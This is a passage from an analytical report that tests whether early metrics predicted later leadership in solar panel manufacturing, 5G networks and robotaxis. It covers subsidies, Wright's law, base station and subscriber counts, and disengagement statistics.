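China's share of module production fell to 80% in 2025, while India's rose to 5% (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026, *Trends of PV industry*). The United States has enough module plants to meet its own demand, but it can make only about 3 GW of cells a year, compared with more than 40 GW of modules, so most of its module plants depend on imported cells. Counting only module factories would greatly overstate how independent of imports the country is.

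### Q-Cells and the exporters

The German company Q-Cells was the world's second-largest cell maker in 2005, behind Sharp of Japan. It passed Sharp in 2007, according to PV Tech's *Q-Cells adds solar cell capacity at multiple sites*, and was expanding in Germany and Malaysia. In 2008 it had 574 MW of capacity and sales of €1.25 billion. It filed for insolvency on 3 April 2012, the fourth major German producer to do so, according to DW's *Solar firm Q-Cells burns out* (2012). The Korean group Hanwha bought it that August for €40 million and kept 1,250 of its 1,550 employees, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Korean solar giant Hanwha saves troubled Q-Cells* (2012).

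Q-Cells collapsed even though its home market had not. Germans installed 7.4 GW of panels in 2010, almost twice as much as in 2009. But module prices had fallen by more than half in three years, and the German government was cutting its support for new panels. Because its rivals could also sell in Germany, Q-Cells could lose money even in the world's largest market.

Chinese firms had almost no home market in 2010, when they made about 10,000 MW of modules and China installed 500 MW. Unless they were building up large stocks, they exported about 95% of their output. Germany made about 2,500 MW of modules that year and installed three times that capacity.

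The Q-Cells business recovered under its new owner. PV Tech's *Hanwha restores Q-CELLS to number 1 solar cell ranking in 2016* (2017) attributes the recovery to high use of its own factories and an improved cell design. This suggests that the company's technology was still competitive in 2012 but that it lacked the money to survive the price collapse.

### Why panels get cheaper as factories make more

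In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual form of Wright's law,

*C* = *aX*ᵇ,

where *C* is the cost of a unit, *X* is the total number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a negative number. Doubling *X* multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is

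*LR* = 1 − 2ᵇ.

After *n* doublings the cost is *C*₀(1 − *LR*)ⁿ, where *C*₀ is the cost at the start.

For silicon modules, *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) gives a learning rate of about 20% over 35 years, which makes *b* about −0.32. The worked example starts at the end of 2010, when the world had about 39 GW of panels and modules averaged $2.10 per watt. It uses installed capacity as a proxy for production. The last column shows a 40% learning rate for comparison.

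| Doublings | World total (GW) | Price at 20% per doubling | Price at 40% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| 1 | 78 | $1.68 | $1.26 |
| 2 | 156 | $1.34 | $0.76 |
| 3 | 312 | $1.08 | $0.45 |
| 4 | 624 | $0.86 | $0.27 |

Prices fell much faster than in the 20% column. The national figures in IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) add up to about 2,600 GW at the end of 2025, just over six doublings from 2010. At 20% per doubling, a module would have cost about $0.54 per watt. The actual price was $0.09, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, which implies a learning rate of about 40%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the 2010 figure is the average price buyers paid in many countries and the recent one is a low world-market price. Manufacturers have also been selling at a loss, but that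 explains little of the difference, since in December 2024 a typical Chinese module cost $0.095 per watt to make and sold for $0.078.

Wright's law also does not establish why costs fall. If total production grows by a constant percentage every year, the law predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage every year, but steady technical progress would produce the same pattern without any learning from production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two models for solar modules and finds that forecasts from cumulative production are only slightly more certain than forecasts from time alone. Falling costs also raise production, since cheaper panels attract more buyers. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes a feedback between falling costs and rising production that a subsidy can start, and notes that it worked for solar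 power but not for nuclear power, whose costs did not fall as output grew.

### How German subsidies paid for Chinese factories

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, an arrangement called a feed-in tariff. Because the tariff paid for electricity regardless of where the panels were made, owners had an incentive to buy the cheapest reliable ones.

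In 2010, even if Germany had used every module it made, it would have needed to import about 5,000 MW. At the average price of $2.10 per watt, those imports would have cost about $10 billion. The true cost was probably higher, because German firms also exported modules. Foreign factories that won these orders gained revenue, scale and production experience. Germans got cheaper panels, but so did buyers in other countries.

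Governments can try to keep orders at home, but this did not secure a large share of module production for Canada or Japan. Ontario, in Canada, required local content for its feed-in tariff and attracted some module makers, but by 2024 Canada was one of several small producers that together made 0.6% of the world's modules. Japan's market was partly closed, and according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), protectionism separated Japanese module prices from the world average after 2010. Japanese buyers were already paying about $4.30 per watt in 2010, twice the average, yet Japan lost almost all of its production.

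Installation counts were therefore poor evidence of industrial strength, though they did measure the demand that made panels cheap. In 2011 IEA PVPS described politicians who hoped fast growth in installations would create jobs at home, and saw growing competition among manufacturers as a risk to that plan. This hope was partly fulfilled. Germany had about 133,000 solar jobs in 2010, more than the United States and three times as many as Japan, but many were in installation and depended on new orders every year.

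### Which numbers pointed to China

The naive guess in 2005 was Japan, which made the most cells at the time but fell behind China and Germany within five years. In 2010 the naive guess was China, which proved correct.

Growth rates were more useful in 2005, but they were not enough to predict who would lead in 2010. Cell output grew by 36% in Japan that year and by 72% in Germany. China at least doubled its output every year from 2004 to 2010, according to Roney (2011). Extending the 2005 rates to 2010, with a doubling every year for China, gives a forecast of about 3,800 MW for Japan, 5,100 for Germany and 4,800 for China. This correctly shows Japan losing its lead, but it puts Germany slightly ahead of China.

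Factory capacity gave a clearer signal. Around 2005, analysts estimated that Chinese cell capacity would pass 500 MW in 2006, more than three times what the country had produced the year before. Companies in the countries that IEA PVPS surveyed had fairly modest plans for the same year. Announced plans were less informative after China had taken the lead. Jäger-Waldau calculated that the plans more than 300 companies had published by April 2011 would give China 38.4% of world capacity in 2015, about the same as its share of cell production in 2010. When the IEA studied the supply chain in 2022, China's share was above 80% at every stage.

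Control of materials did not predict which country would lead in solar cells. China led in cells before it led in polysilicon. In 2005 the United States made about half of the world's polysilicon and China made almost none. Silicon was scarce, and IEA PVPS expected companies that controlled their supply to have an advantage. Chinese cell makers grew anyway on imported silicon, which still met almost half of their needs in 2010. The price of polysilicon fell from about $500 per kilogram in 2008 to just over $50 at the end of 2009, so a secure supply was no longer much of an advantage.

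The best production equipment did not protect the older producers either. Jäger-Waldau notes that a company could buy a complete line for silicon cells and have it running relatively quickly. A newcomer could buy much of the knowledge that European, Japanese and American firms had built up over decades, and compete on scale and price. This may be the largest difference between solar panels and advanced chips, where the United States can still limit what Chinese factories buy.

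Cost per watt should be the best predictor, because buyers choose panels largely by price, but analysts had few good figures for it. Published module prices are those in the buyer's country, so they reflect tariffs and trade barriers as much as production costs. Companies kept their own costs confidential, especially as competition grew.

Research spending was the weakest predictor. The United States had the largest public research budget in 2005 and 2010, but its share of cell production fell from 5% in 2010 to 0.6% in 2024. In 2010, two German ministries committed €100 million to research to make the country's solar industry more competitive, and German companies promised another €500 million, but the German cell maker Q-Cells was insolvent less than two years later.

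### Why production moved

Cheap labour is the oldest explanation for China's lead in solar manufacturing, but it can't account for the whole pattern. IEA PVPS used it in 2011 when it described mass production moving to countries with low labour costs. Joining cells into modules takes more labour than refining silicon, which needs large and expensive plants. If wages were decisive, China's share would be higher in modules than in polysilicon, but in 2024 it was 86.5% for modules and 93% for polysilicon. Tariffs weaken this comparison a little, since the United States and India both protect module assembly. But Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also had low wages, and none of them made more than 3% of the world's modules in 2024.

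Access to capital probably mattered more. PI Magazine Asia's *Bankrupted Q-Cells Bought Out* attributes Q-Cells' failure to the financial crisis and well-funded Chinese competitors. Jäger-Waldau wrote in 2011 that companies with limited access to capital were already struggling as prices fell. From 2011 to 2022, China invested ten times as much as Europe in new supply capacity, according to PV Tech's *‘Diversification is a must’*.

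Analysts disagree about where the money for China's solar factories came from. IEA's *The world needs more diverse solar panel supply chains* links the Chinese government's industrial and innovation policy both to China's dominance and to the fall in the price of solar power. IEA PVPS, in its 2025 survey, attributes the recent excess of Chinese factories mainly to private investment. Both can be right if policy helped to start the industry and private companies then overbuilt it. Subsidies can't be the whole explanation for China's dominance, because Germany, Japan and the United States also spent heavily on solar power. Germany's largest programme subsidised the buyers of panels, who could choose panels made abroad.

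### Cheap electricity and unprofitable factories

Germany lost the panel factories but still gets electricity from its panels. In 2011 large German solar plants produced power at about 15 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Photon International survey sees solar cell production potentially increasing 80% to 67GW* (2011). In a 2024 German auction for new solar plants, the average winning price was 5.5 US cents, about two-thirds lower. Only about 15% of the panels Germany had at the end of 2025 were installed before 2011, so it bought most of them after the price had begun to collapse. It still has to pay the high early tariffs until their 20-year terms end.

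Germany has also kept part of its lead in use. At the end of 2025 China had 1,463 GW of panels, the United States 268, Germany 117 and Japan 103. Per person, Germany had about 1.4 kilowatts and China about 1.0, with Japan and the United States near 0.8. The 2010 figures per person therefore correctly indicated which of the four countries would have the most solar capacity per person, but not that China would pass Japan and the United States.

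Installers also earn money in whichever country the panels go to. IEA PVPS valued the world's installation market at $410 billion in 2024 and counted 9.1 million solar jobs, of which 6.5 million were in China.

Chinese manufacturers have paid for part of this through heavy losses. Five of the largest (Jinko, Longi, JA Solar, Trina and Tongwei) expected to lose a combined $4.6 billion to $5.2 billion in 2025. Factories worldwide could make more than 1,400 GW of modules that year, but they made about 810 GW, and buyers installed 698 GW. The industry has had excess capacity before. In 2010 module plants outside China ran at 62% of capacity, and at the end of 2021, according to S&P Global (2022), the world could make at least twice as many wafers, cells and panels as it needed. Low utilisation predicted falling prices and bankruptcies, but not a fall in China's share.

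The Chinese government has promised to remove excess capacity, and on 1 April 2026 it ended a 9% tax refund on exported panels. Nine polysilicon makers and an industry association set up a joint company to absorb the surplus, but in January 2026 the market regulator warned that the company might break competition law, and prices started to fall again. In early March a standard module still sold for about $0.09 per watt.

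China currently earns little profit from its share, but other countries depend on its factories. A single wafer plant in Inner Mongolia could meet all the solar demand of the European Union and India, according to an IEA report described in pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

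## 5G: base stations, subscribers and what the networks delivered

Germany led the world in installed solar panels but lost the factories that made them. Officials and analysts gave deployment counts even more weight for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. They expected the country that built the biggest network first to win the new industries that would run on it, such as automated factories and driverless cars. Operators began selling 5G widely in 2019, so there are now seven years of results.

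### The forecasts of 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 the consultancy Analysys Mason ranked ten countries by their readiness for 5G, putting China narrowly ahead of South Korea, the United States and Japan. It compared operators' launch plans, government rules on putting up equipment, and plans for spectrum, the radio frequencies that networks use. CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry, commissioned the research, as disclosed in Analysys Mason's *China holds narrow lead in global race to 5G* (2018). CTIA's president said that the United States would not get a second chance to win the race. She asked for two things that CTIA's members wanted, looser local zoning rules and more mid-band spectrum, which carries a lot of data over useful distances.

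In August 2019, TechCentral reported on a US Defense Department study that estimated that China had about 350,000 "5G-operable" base stations, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. That was nearly ten times the American number. The figure looks far too high. According to TeleGeography's *China*, the three state-owned operators launched commercial service only on 31 October 2019, and the stations they reported at the end of that year add up to at most 170,000. The Defense Department probably included equipment that operators could convert to 5G later.

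Forecasters treated these counts as predictors of much more than good phone service. A Deloitte analyst told reporters that the first mover could build business models on 5G and export them. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr said that the next five years would decide who dominated 5G's territory and applications. His forecast is easier to check than most because it specifies an outcome and a date, February 2025.

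Some people doubted the idea of a race from the start. In *The race to 5G doesn't matter, it's the results that matter* (Nicoll, 2018), a telecoms analyst listed 17 5G "firsts" that operators had announced in 2018. He argued that a large Chinese network would barely affect other countries, except by giving equipment makers experience and lowering prices for everyone.

### Did leading in 4G pay?

CTIA published the readiness ranking with a second study, which it had commissioned from the firm Recon Analytics. The firm said that winning the race to 4G had added nearly $100 billion to American GDP and increased wireless jobs by 84%, while Japan and Europe had lost jobs when they lost their lead. The $100 billion is about half a percent of American GDP in 2018.

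The claim depends on what "winning" means. Nicoll points out that the Nordic operator TeliaSonera launched 4G first, and that the small carrier MetroPCS was first in the United States. Neither became known as the winner. Verizon launched later but did better because it offered many devices in the largest cities, and subscriptions took off only when smartphones arrived.

The direction of cause is also doubtful. Apple and Google had released their smartphone platforms before Verizon launched 4G in December 2010. The success of those platforms probably explains much of the growth in American apps, and the two companies could sell to users on any country's network. Fast networks at home may have helped American developers start earlier, but the study's headline numbers don't separate that effect from other causes.

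A rise in jobs after 4G arrived also doesn't measure the value of *leading*. Every rich country eventually built 4G, so the gain from leading is only the gain from having it earlier. Suppose a full 4G network adds $100 billion a year to an economy. A country that gets it two years late loses up to $200 billion once, then has the same annual benefit as the leader. A lasting gain would have to come from an industry that the early country captured and kept. American firms did keep their lead in apps, but none of the five main suppliers of 5G network equipment (Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei, ZTE and Samsung) was American. The 4G record is therefore weak evidence that a lead in 5G would pay.

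### Base stations and sites

In *The Great 5G Race* (Brake and Bruer, 2020), two analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, examined how each country counted. They distinguish three units:

- A **cell site** is a physical location, such as a tower. American operators generally report these.
- A **base station** is one operator's equipment at a site. Chinese operators generally report these, and one site often holds several.
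- A **logical site** is one frequency band on one piece of equipment. A Huawei representative described a single room holding China Unicom equipment for four bands, which counted as four logical sites.

Brake and Bruer then converted China's expected total for the end of 2020 into American units. They assumed that each site held one base station for each of the three operators:

600,000 base stations ÷ 3 = 200,000 sites

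1.39 billion people ÷ 200,000 sites ≈ 7,000 people per site

American operators added 46,000 cell sites in 2019, or one for every 7,134 people. Brake and Bruer concluded that China and the United States were "neck-and-neck", but that the United States was clearly ahead if the Chinese figure included logical sites.

The conversion also has weaknesses. It compares everything China would have built by the end of 2020 with what the United States built in a single year. Some of the new American sites may have carried only 4G at first, which would overstate the American total, but the calculation also omits older sites that operators had upgraded, which understates it.

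The divisor of three is doubtful too. China Telecom and China Unicom agreed to build their 5G network jointly, and China Mobile teamed up with a newcomer, China Broadnet. If a typical site held two base stations instead of three, China would have had 300,000 sites, or one for every 4,600 people, and a clear lead. The logical-site problem was probably smaller for 5G than in the Huawei example, because the four bands in that room belonged to 2G, 3G and 4G, which a count of 5G stations would leave out.

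A high base station count also partly reflects low costs. In 2019 an analyst at the bank Jefferies estimated that a 5G base station would cost about $30,000 in China and $65,000 on average in other developed markets. Chinese operators also received their spectrum almost free, while American operators had bid $2.7 billion in two auctions.

### Package subscribers and people with a 5G phone

Subscriber counts overstated 5G use because Chinese operators reported "5G package customers", which included anyone on a 5G tariff, even without a 5G phone or local 5G coverage. In September 2020 China Mobile and China Telecom together reported 150 million of these customers, but manufacturers had shipped only 94 million 5G devices in China. Even if all those devices had gone to the two operators' customers, at least 56 million people, or 37% of the reported total, could not have been using 5G.

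Official pressure helps explain the gap. China's industry ministry told operators to speed up the move to 5G, and some then sold 5G plans for less than 4G plans or pushed customers to switch. Operators listed 9 million 5G users in October 2019, before the service launched. The ministry later told them to clean up their sales practices. This is a good example of Goodhart's law, because moving a customer to a 5G plan is much easier than getting them a 5G phone.

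Recent subscriber figures are more believable but still need care. At the end of October 2026 China had 1.326 billion 5G subscriptions, or 71.6% of all mobile subscriptions, according to ministry figures in *2026年10月中国户均流量25.28GB创新高* (杨, 2026). Yicai Global's *China to Establish Complete Next-Gen Communication Network by 2030* (2026) reports that the same ministry's new five-year plan puts 5G adoption at 86% in 2025. The figures differ mainly because the first is a share of mobile subscriptions and the second is a ratio of subscriptions to population. At the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 billion 5G subscriptions, equal to 86% of its population of 1.4 billion but only 66% of its mobile subscriptions. Many people have more than one subscription, so the 86% figure does not mean that 86% of people use 5G.

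### How the unit picks the leader

The table compares several counts from 2021 to 2023. The station figures come from S&P Global analyst Keith (2022), and the third row applies Brake and Bruer's assumption to them.

| Measure | Date | China | United States | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations | 2021 | 1.3 million | 100,000 | China |
| People per base station | 2021 | 1,100 | 3,300 | China |
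| People per site, if China has three stations per site and the US count is of sites | 2021 | 3,300 | 3,300 | Level |
| Cities with 5G | 2023 | 356 | 503 | United States |

The American station count dates from mid-2021 and the Chinese one from December, so the first three rows slightly favour China.

The count of cities comes from Viavi, a company that makes network testing equipment. In *US tops China in 5G race...sort of* (Lennighan, 2023), a telecoms journalist objected that the count ignores population and how many cities each country has. The Chinese figure had not changed since June 2021, which suggests that China had run out of cities to add. A city also counts once whether it has ten base stations or ten thousand. Viavi itself noted that China was still ahead in speeds, subscribers and base stations.

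Of these measures, people per station comes closest to what a phone user would notice, because everyone near a station shares its capacity. It still treats all stations as equal, although they differ greatly in the spectrum they use and the network they connect to.

### Non-standalone and standalone networks

Every mobile network has a radio part, which includes the base stations, and a core, the central system that manages connections and routes data. Operators could launch 5G quickly by attaching new 5G radios to their existing 4G core, an arrangement called non-standalone 5G. Standalone 5G also has a new core, which costs more and needs engineers with different skills.

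The difference between standalone and non-standalone networks matters a great deal to a factory but little to someone watching a video. A standalone network can reserve part of its capacity for one customer, respond with very short and predictable delays, and connect large numbers of sensors, which non-standalone networks mostly can't do. Factories also send far more data than they receive. *The State of 5G 2026* (Amaya and Bahia, 2026), a study by the research arm of the GSMA, the mobile operators' global association, estimates that a system of several inspection cameras may need more than 100 megabits per second (Mbps) of upload capacity.

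Amaya and Bahia compared non-standalone and standalone 5G using speed tests from the second half of 2025. In the slowest tenth of tests, download speeds were about 35 Mbps on non-standalone networks and almost 140 Mbps on standalone ones. The new core explains only part of this gap, because operators with standalone networks also tend to have more spectrum.

Counting launches hides most of the differences between countries. About 19 operators had launched standalone 5G by the end of 2021, and more than 80 had by early 2026. About 65% of the 46 markets that Amaya and Bahia cover have at least one such operator, but standalone 5G accounts for more than 10% of 5G speed tests in only six. China is far ahead at about 80%, and the United States is fourth at 32%. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said in 2019 that China could lead in standalone 5G, as it now does, but that American restrictions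 on Huawei might slow it down.

### Coverage and speed

At the end of 2021 the ministry was aiming for 3.6 million stations by the end of 2025. China had 4.838 million by then, or 34.4 for every 10,000 people, according to APP's *China's 5G base stations top 4.83 million by end of 2025*. By October 2026 it had 5.281 million. The networks reach every town and over 95% of administrative villages, according to Xinhua's *China's 5G mobile subscriptions top 70 pct of total* (2026). China's lead in stations in 2019 and 2020 therefore pointed to wide coverage, though this is a modest success for the metric because stations provide the coverage.

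Amaya and Bahia give about 340 "sites" per 100,000 people for China, compared with an average of 460 for the richer Asia-Pacific markets, including South Korea, Hong Kong and Australia, where networks cover 99% of people. Their figure for China matches the ministry's figure for base stations, so sites and base stations are still getting mixed up.

Speed is a more independent outcome, and the American ranking on it changed a great deal. In August 2020 the testing company Opensignal ranked the United States last of 12 countries for 5G downloads, at 50.9 Mbps, as Pressman (2020) reported in *By one key measure of tech prowess, the U.S. ranks dead last*. Saudi Arabia was first at 414.2 Mbps. By July 2026 the United States had a median mobile speed of 189 Mbps, twelfth in the world, and China was thirteenth with 180, according to Ookla figures in *Vietnam's mobile internet speed breaks into global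 top 10* (Thanh Ha and Duc Thien, 2026). China's users therefore did not have faster service than Americans, despite its many more base stations. The 2020 test covers only 5G and the 2026 figures cover all mobile connections, so comparing them doesn't show how much American speeds rose. T-Mobile was well above the national figure, with a median 5G download speed of 314 Mbps in the first half of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *T-Mobile, AT&T Fiber top latest Ookla US connectivity report*.

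The 2018 readiness study ranked the United States third overall, but its less prominent figure for mid-band spectrum was a better warning of the American problem. The study projected that the United States would be sixth of the ten countries in available mid-band spectrum by the end of that year. The United States was also one of only three with no announced plan to give mobile operators exclusive use of such spectrum by the end of 2020. American operators instead put much of their effort into high-band spectrum, which is very fast but covers only short distances.

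### South Korea's early launch

South Korea's operators were the first to sell 5G, in April 2019, and the early start served ordinary phone users well. The country ranked second in Opensignal's 2020 test, at 312 Mbps. *Opensignal 5G Awards* (Daws, 2026) reports that SK Telecom was still among the winners for download speed in the 2026 awards, while T-Mobile was among the leaders in coverage and reliability.

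The high-band part of the plan failed. In 2018 the South Korean government sold all three operators licences at 28 gigahertz, on condition that each build 15,000 base stations. High-band signals don't travel far and walls block them, so a network needs many stations, and the operators saw few customers who would pay for it. They built only a small share of the required stations, and the government cancelled all three licences in 2022 and 2023. A new company won the spectrum in January 2024 but lost it within months because it had not raised the promised capital. Counting licences in 2018 would have misleadingly placed South Korea among the leaders in the most advanced form of 5G.

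Amaya and Bahia's composite index for the end of 2025 scores China at 70, the United States and South Korea at 69 and Japan at 62. This is nearly the same order as in 2018, but it only weakly confirms the earlier ranking because both include spectrum and base stations. The one-point difference between China and the United States is effectively a tie, and the smaller markets of Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Finland scored higher than all four countries.

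### Equipment makers

China's building programme gave its equipment makers a huge home market. Huawei and ZTE supplied the vast majority of the country's 5G radio equipment by 2021, although Ericsson and Nokia still won small portions of China Mobile's contracts that year. The two European companies' sales in China had collapsed by 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China's telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* (2026). China has more than 40% of the world's 5G users, by the calculation in TelecomTV's *China's 5G scale is immense*, so its home market alone can support large suppliers.

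In 5G, unlike in German solar power, deployment went together with industrial strength. China's state-owned operators bought their base stations mostly from domestic firms. Huawei was already the world's largest telecoms equipment supplier before China launched 5G, so the building programme did more to protect Huawei's position than to create it.

Outside China, the ranking of suppliers at the end of 2021 again depended on what was counted. Nokia claimed more 5G deals than Ericsson (214 against 170), but Ericsson had more networks in operation (109 against 74). Huawei cited 50 commercial contracts and more than 140 networks, without separating phone companies from private customers. Keith estimated that it had about 100 mobile operators as customers, even after several Western governments had pushed it out. In 2019 the Defense Department reasonably worried that cheap Chinese equipment would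 appeal to developing countries. Its larger fear, that the rest of the world would accept Chinese products as the better option, came only partly true.

### The promised new services

The evidence for new industries is much thinner. The best case is China's use of 5G in business. Amaya and Bahia report more than 4,000 5G-connected factories there, along with large projects in ports, energy, healthcare and logistics. They also say that recurring revenue at Chinese mobile operators has grown by about 8% a year since the launch of 5G, twice the average for the more advanced markets. China also has by far the most connected devices, with 3.1 billion on its mobile networks in October 2026, though this count includes devices that use older technologies.

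These are mostly deployment counts again. A connected factory may run its whole production line on 5G or use it for a few cameras, and 4,000 is a small number in a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial companies. The latest revenue figures don't suggest a boom either. Total Chinese telecoms revenue, which includes fixed lines and cloud services, rose by 0.7% in 2025 and fell by 2.6% in the first ten months of 2026. Mobile data traffic grew by 16.8% in those ten months. The ministry also reports that the volume of telecoms business, measured at the previous year's prices, grew by 7.2%, which, given the fall in revenue, implies that prices fell by about 9%.

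In the United States, the most successful new service has been home broadband over the mobile network. It had more than 15 million connections at the end of 2025, and Verizon earned $2.1 billion from it in 2024. In 2018 Nicoll singled it out as a use of 5G with a business case. It mainly competes with cable and fibre, so some of its revenue has shifted from other broadband companies rather than coming from a new industry.

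Elsewhere, mobile revenues have stayed roughly flat since 5G arrived. Even the GSMA, which has reason to be optimistic, expects standalone 5G to raise mobile revenues by at most 5% by 2030. Barr's deadline passed in February 2025 without any country dominating a major new class of 5G applications. Supporters of the race can fairly reply that industrial uses need standalone networks, which most countries have barely begun to use, and that China would then be the first to benefit. If so, the share of traffic on standalone networks is the most useful metric, though it doesn't show whether the factories using those networks produce more.

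### From the 5G race to the 6G race

The race claims supported very different policies. In 2018 President Trump's administration considered building a government-owned 5G network, but dropped the idea after regulators and companies objected. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, then took a market-based approach that resembled CTIA's requests. In September 2018 it limited the fees that cities could charge for small 5G stations and set deadlines for permits. It then auctioned a large block of mid-band spectrum, for which operators had bid about $81 billion by early 2021. The government also cut Huawei off from American components in 2019.

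The mid-band auction addressed a real weakness and probably contributed to the recovery in American speeds. T-Mobile's 2020 purchase of Sprint, which gave it a large holding of mid-band spectrum, must have helped too. The comparison of total base stations added to the alarm, but officials could not have learned from it what to fix. Brake and Bruer thought the station counts were misleading but still wanted faster American deployment, so the case for better spectrum and permit rules did not depend on treating deployment as a race.

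The same language has returned for 6G, which operators expect to launch around 2030. In December 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Winning the 6G Race*, directing federal agencies to start freeing spectrum for it. China's plan of September 2026 still states its goals mainly as deployment counts. It calls for 50 base stations per 10,000 people by 2030, up from 34 in 2025, and an adoption rate of 95%. It promises commercial 6G only "in due time".

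## Autonomous vehicles: readiness rankings, test miles and paid driverless rides

In 2018, forecasters expected 5G networks to make driverless cars possible, and consultants were already ranking countries and companies on driverless technology. The technology has reached the public as the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers without a driver. A ride is driverless if no employee is in the car, and supervised if an employee on board can take over. The rankings are judged here by whether they predicted who sells driverless rides on a large scale in 2026, six to nine years later.

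Counterpoint Research's *Robotaxis Have Proved They Can Drive. Can They Scale?* (2026) puts four operators at the centre of the market. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is American. WeRide, Pony.ai and the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go are Chinese. Tesla started later.

### Readiness scores, company rankings, patents and orders

The consultancy KPMG published an Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index from 2018 to 2020. The last edition scored 30 countries on 28 measures of policy, technology, infrastructure and consumer acceptance. Singapore came first, followed by the Netherlands, Norway and the United States, and China came 20th. Small rich countries scored well on measures such as road quality and mobile coverage, which made up for having few companies that could build the cars.

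KPMG's ranking assessed countries more as places to use driverless cars than as places that make them, and it was a little more accurate about use. The United Arab Emirates, which ranked eighth in 2020, now hosts several paid driverless services. But China's low rank was a serious error, because China is one of the top two countries for using robotaxis as well as for making them.

Navigant Research, which later became Guidehouse Insights, ranked companies instead, scoring each on ten criteria, including vision, partners, technology and staying power. In 2017 it put Ford first, then General Motors (GM), Renault-Nissan and Daimler, with Waymo seventh. Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. The 2020 ranking had a top four of Waymo, Ford, GM's subsidiary Cruise and Baidu, which was much closer to the present order, and put Tesla last. But Waymo had already been selling rides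 in Arizona for more than a year, so a naive guess would also have put it first.

Germany led in patents on autonomous driving. The German Economic Institute in Cologne counted 5,839 from 2010 to mid-2017, of which Bosch held 958, Audi 516 and Continental 439. Google was tenth with 338. But none of the four leading operators in 2026 is German, and Bosch and Daimler ended their joint robotaxi project in 2021. The patents may still have been valuable, because Bosch and Continental sell driver-assistance parts to many carmakers.

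Of the early metrics, announced orders most exaggerated future deployment. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars, but these were maximums and committed it to very little. Uber said in 2017 that it would buy up to 24,000 Volvos, but it sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, which is about 5% of the 82,000 in its 2018 agreements.

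Shorter-term plans have been more reliable. In 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars and planned to add 2,000 through 2026, and it reached 3,500 by mid-2026. Stumpf relays a report that it now aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean adding as many cars in ten weeks as it had put on the road in its whole history.

### Miles per disengagement

California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their miles and their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the results. These were the top five for 2019:

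| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,476 |

Baidu's first place rested on six disengagements, and three more would have put it behind both Waymo and Cruise. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, a count of six is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, a range that includes Waymo's result. Baidu had averaged only 206 miles per disengagement a year earlier. An 88-fold improvement in one year more likely reflects a change in where the cars drove, or in what the company reported, than a change in the technology alone.

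The companies decided both. Suppose a car needs a human to take over every 1,000 miles in a city centre and every 20,000 miles in a quiet suburb. It averages about 6,900 miles per disengagement if it does 10% of its test miles in the centre, but only about 1,900 if it does half of them there. A company that wanted to learn quickly would test more on difficult streets and report a worse average.

The definition also left room for judgement. When a driver took over to let an ambulance pass or because of a construction site ahead, it could be unclear whether the takeover was necessary. Waymo replayed takeovers in simulation to decide which ones had mattered for safety, and Cruise left out those it considered precautionary. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt attacked the ranking in an article, *The Disengagement Myth*, in January 2020, a month before the 2019 figures came out. Cruise had an interest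 in criticising the ranking, but it was also one of the companies that the metric made look good.

The mileage column was the more useful part of the reports. Waymo drove the most test miles in 2019, followed by Cruise, Pony.ai and Baidu, and three of those companies are among today's four leading operators. Test miles cost money, and a company usually pays for them only if it is serious about launching a service. However, the count would have missed any company that tested elsewhere, and most Chinese testing took place in China.

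| Metric | Top places at the time | Those among the four leading operators, or their home countries, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG readiness, 2020 | Singapore, Netherlands, Norway, United States | United States |
| Navigant, 2017 | Ford, GM, Renault-Nissan, Daimler | None |
| Navigant, 2020 | Waymo, Ford, Cruise, Baidu | Waymo, Baidu |
| Patents, 2010–17 | Bosch, Audi, Continental | None |
| Miles per disengagement, 2019 | Baidu, Waymo, Cruise, AutoX, Pony.ai | Baidu, Waymo, Pony.ai |
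| Test miles in California, 2019 | Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai, Baidu | Waymo, Pony.ai, Baidu |

A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so the metric can't be used once a real driverless service begins. The nearest substitute is remote assistance, in which office staff help a car that has stopped. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services in the state, to report that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. That doesn't mean they drove worse than in 2019, because a stop for remote advice is a much milder event than a driver grabbing the wheel.

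### Fleet and city counts before two shutdowns

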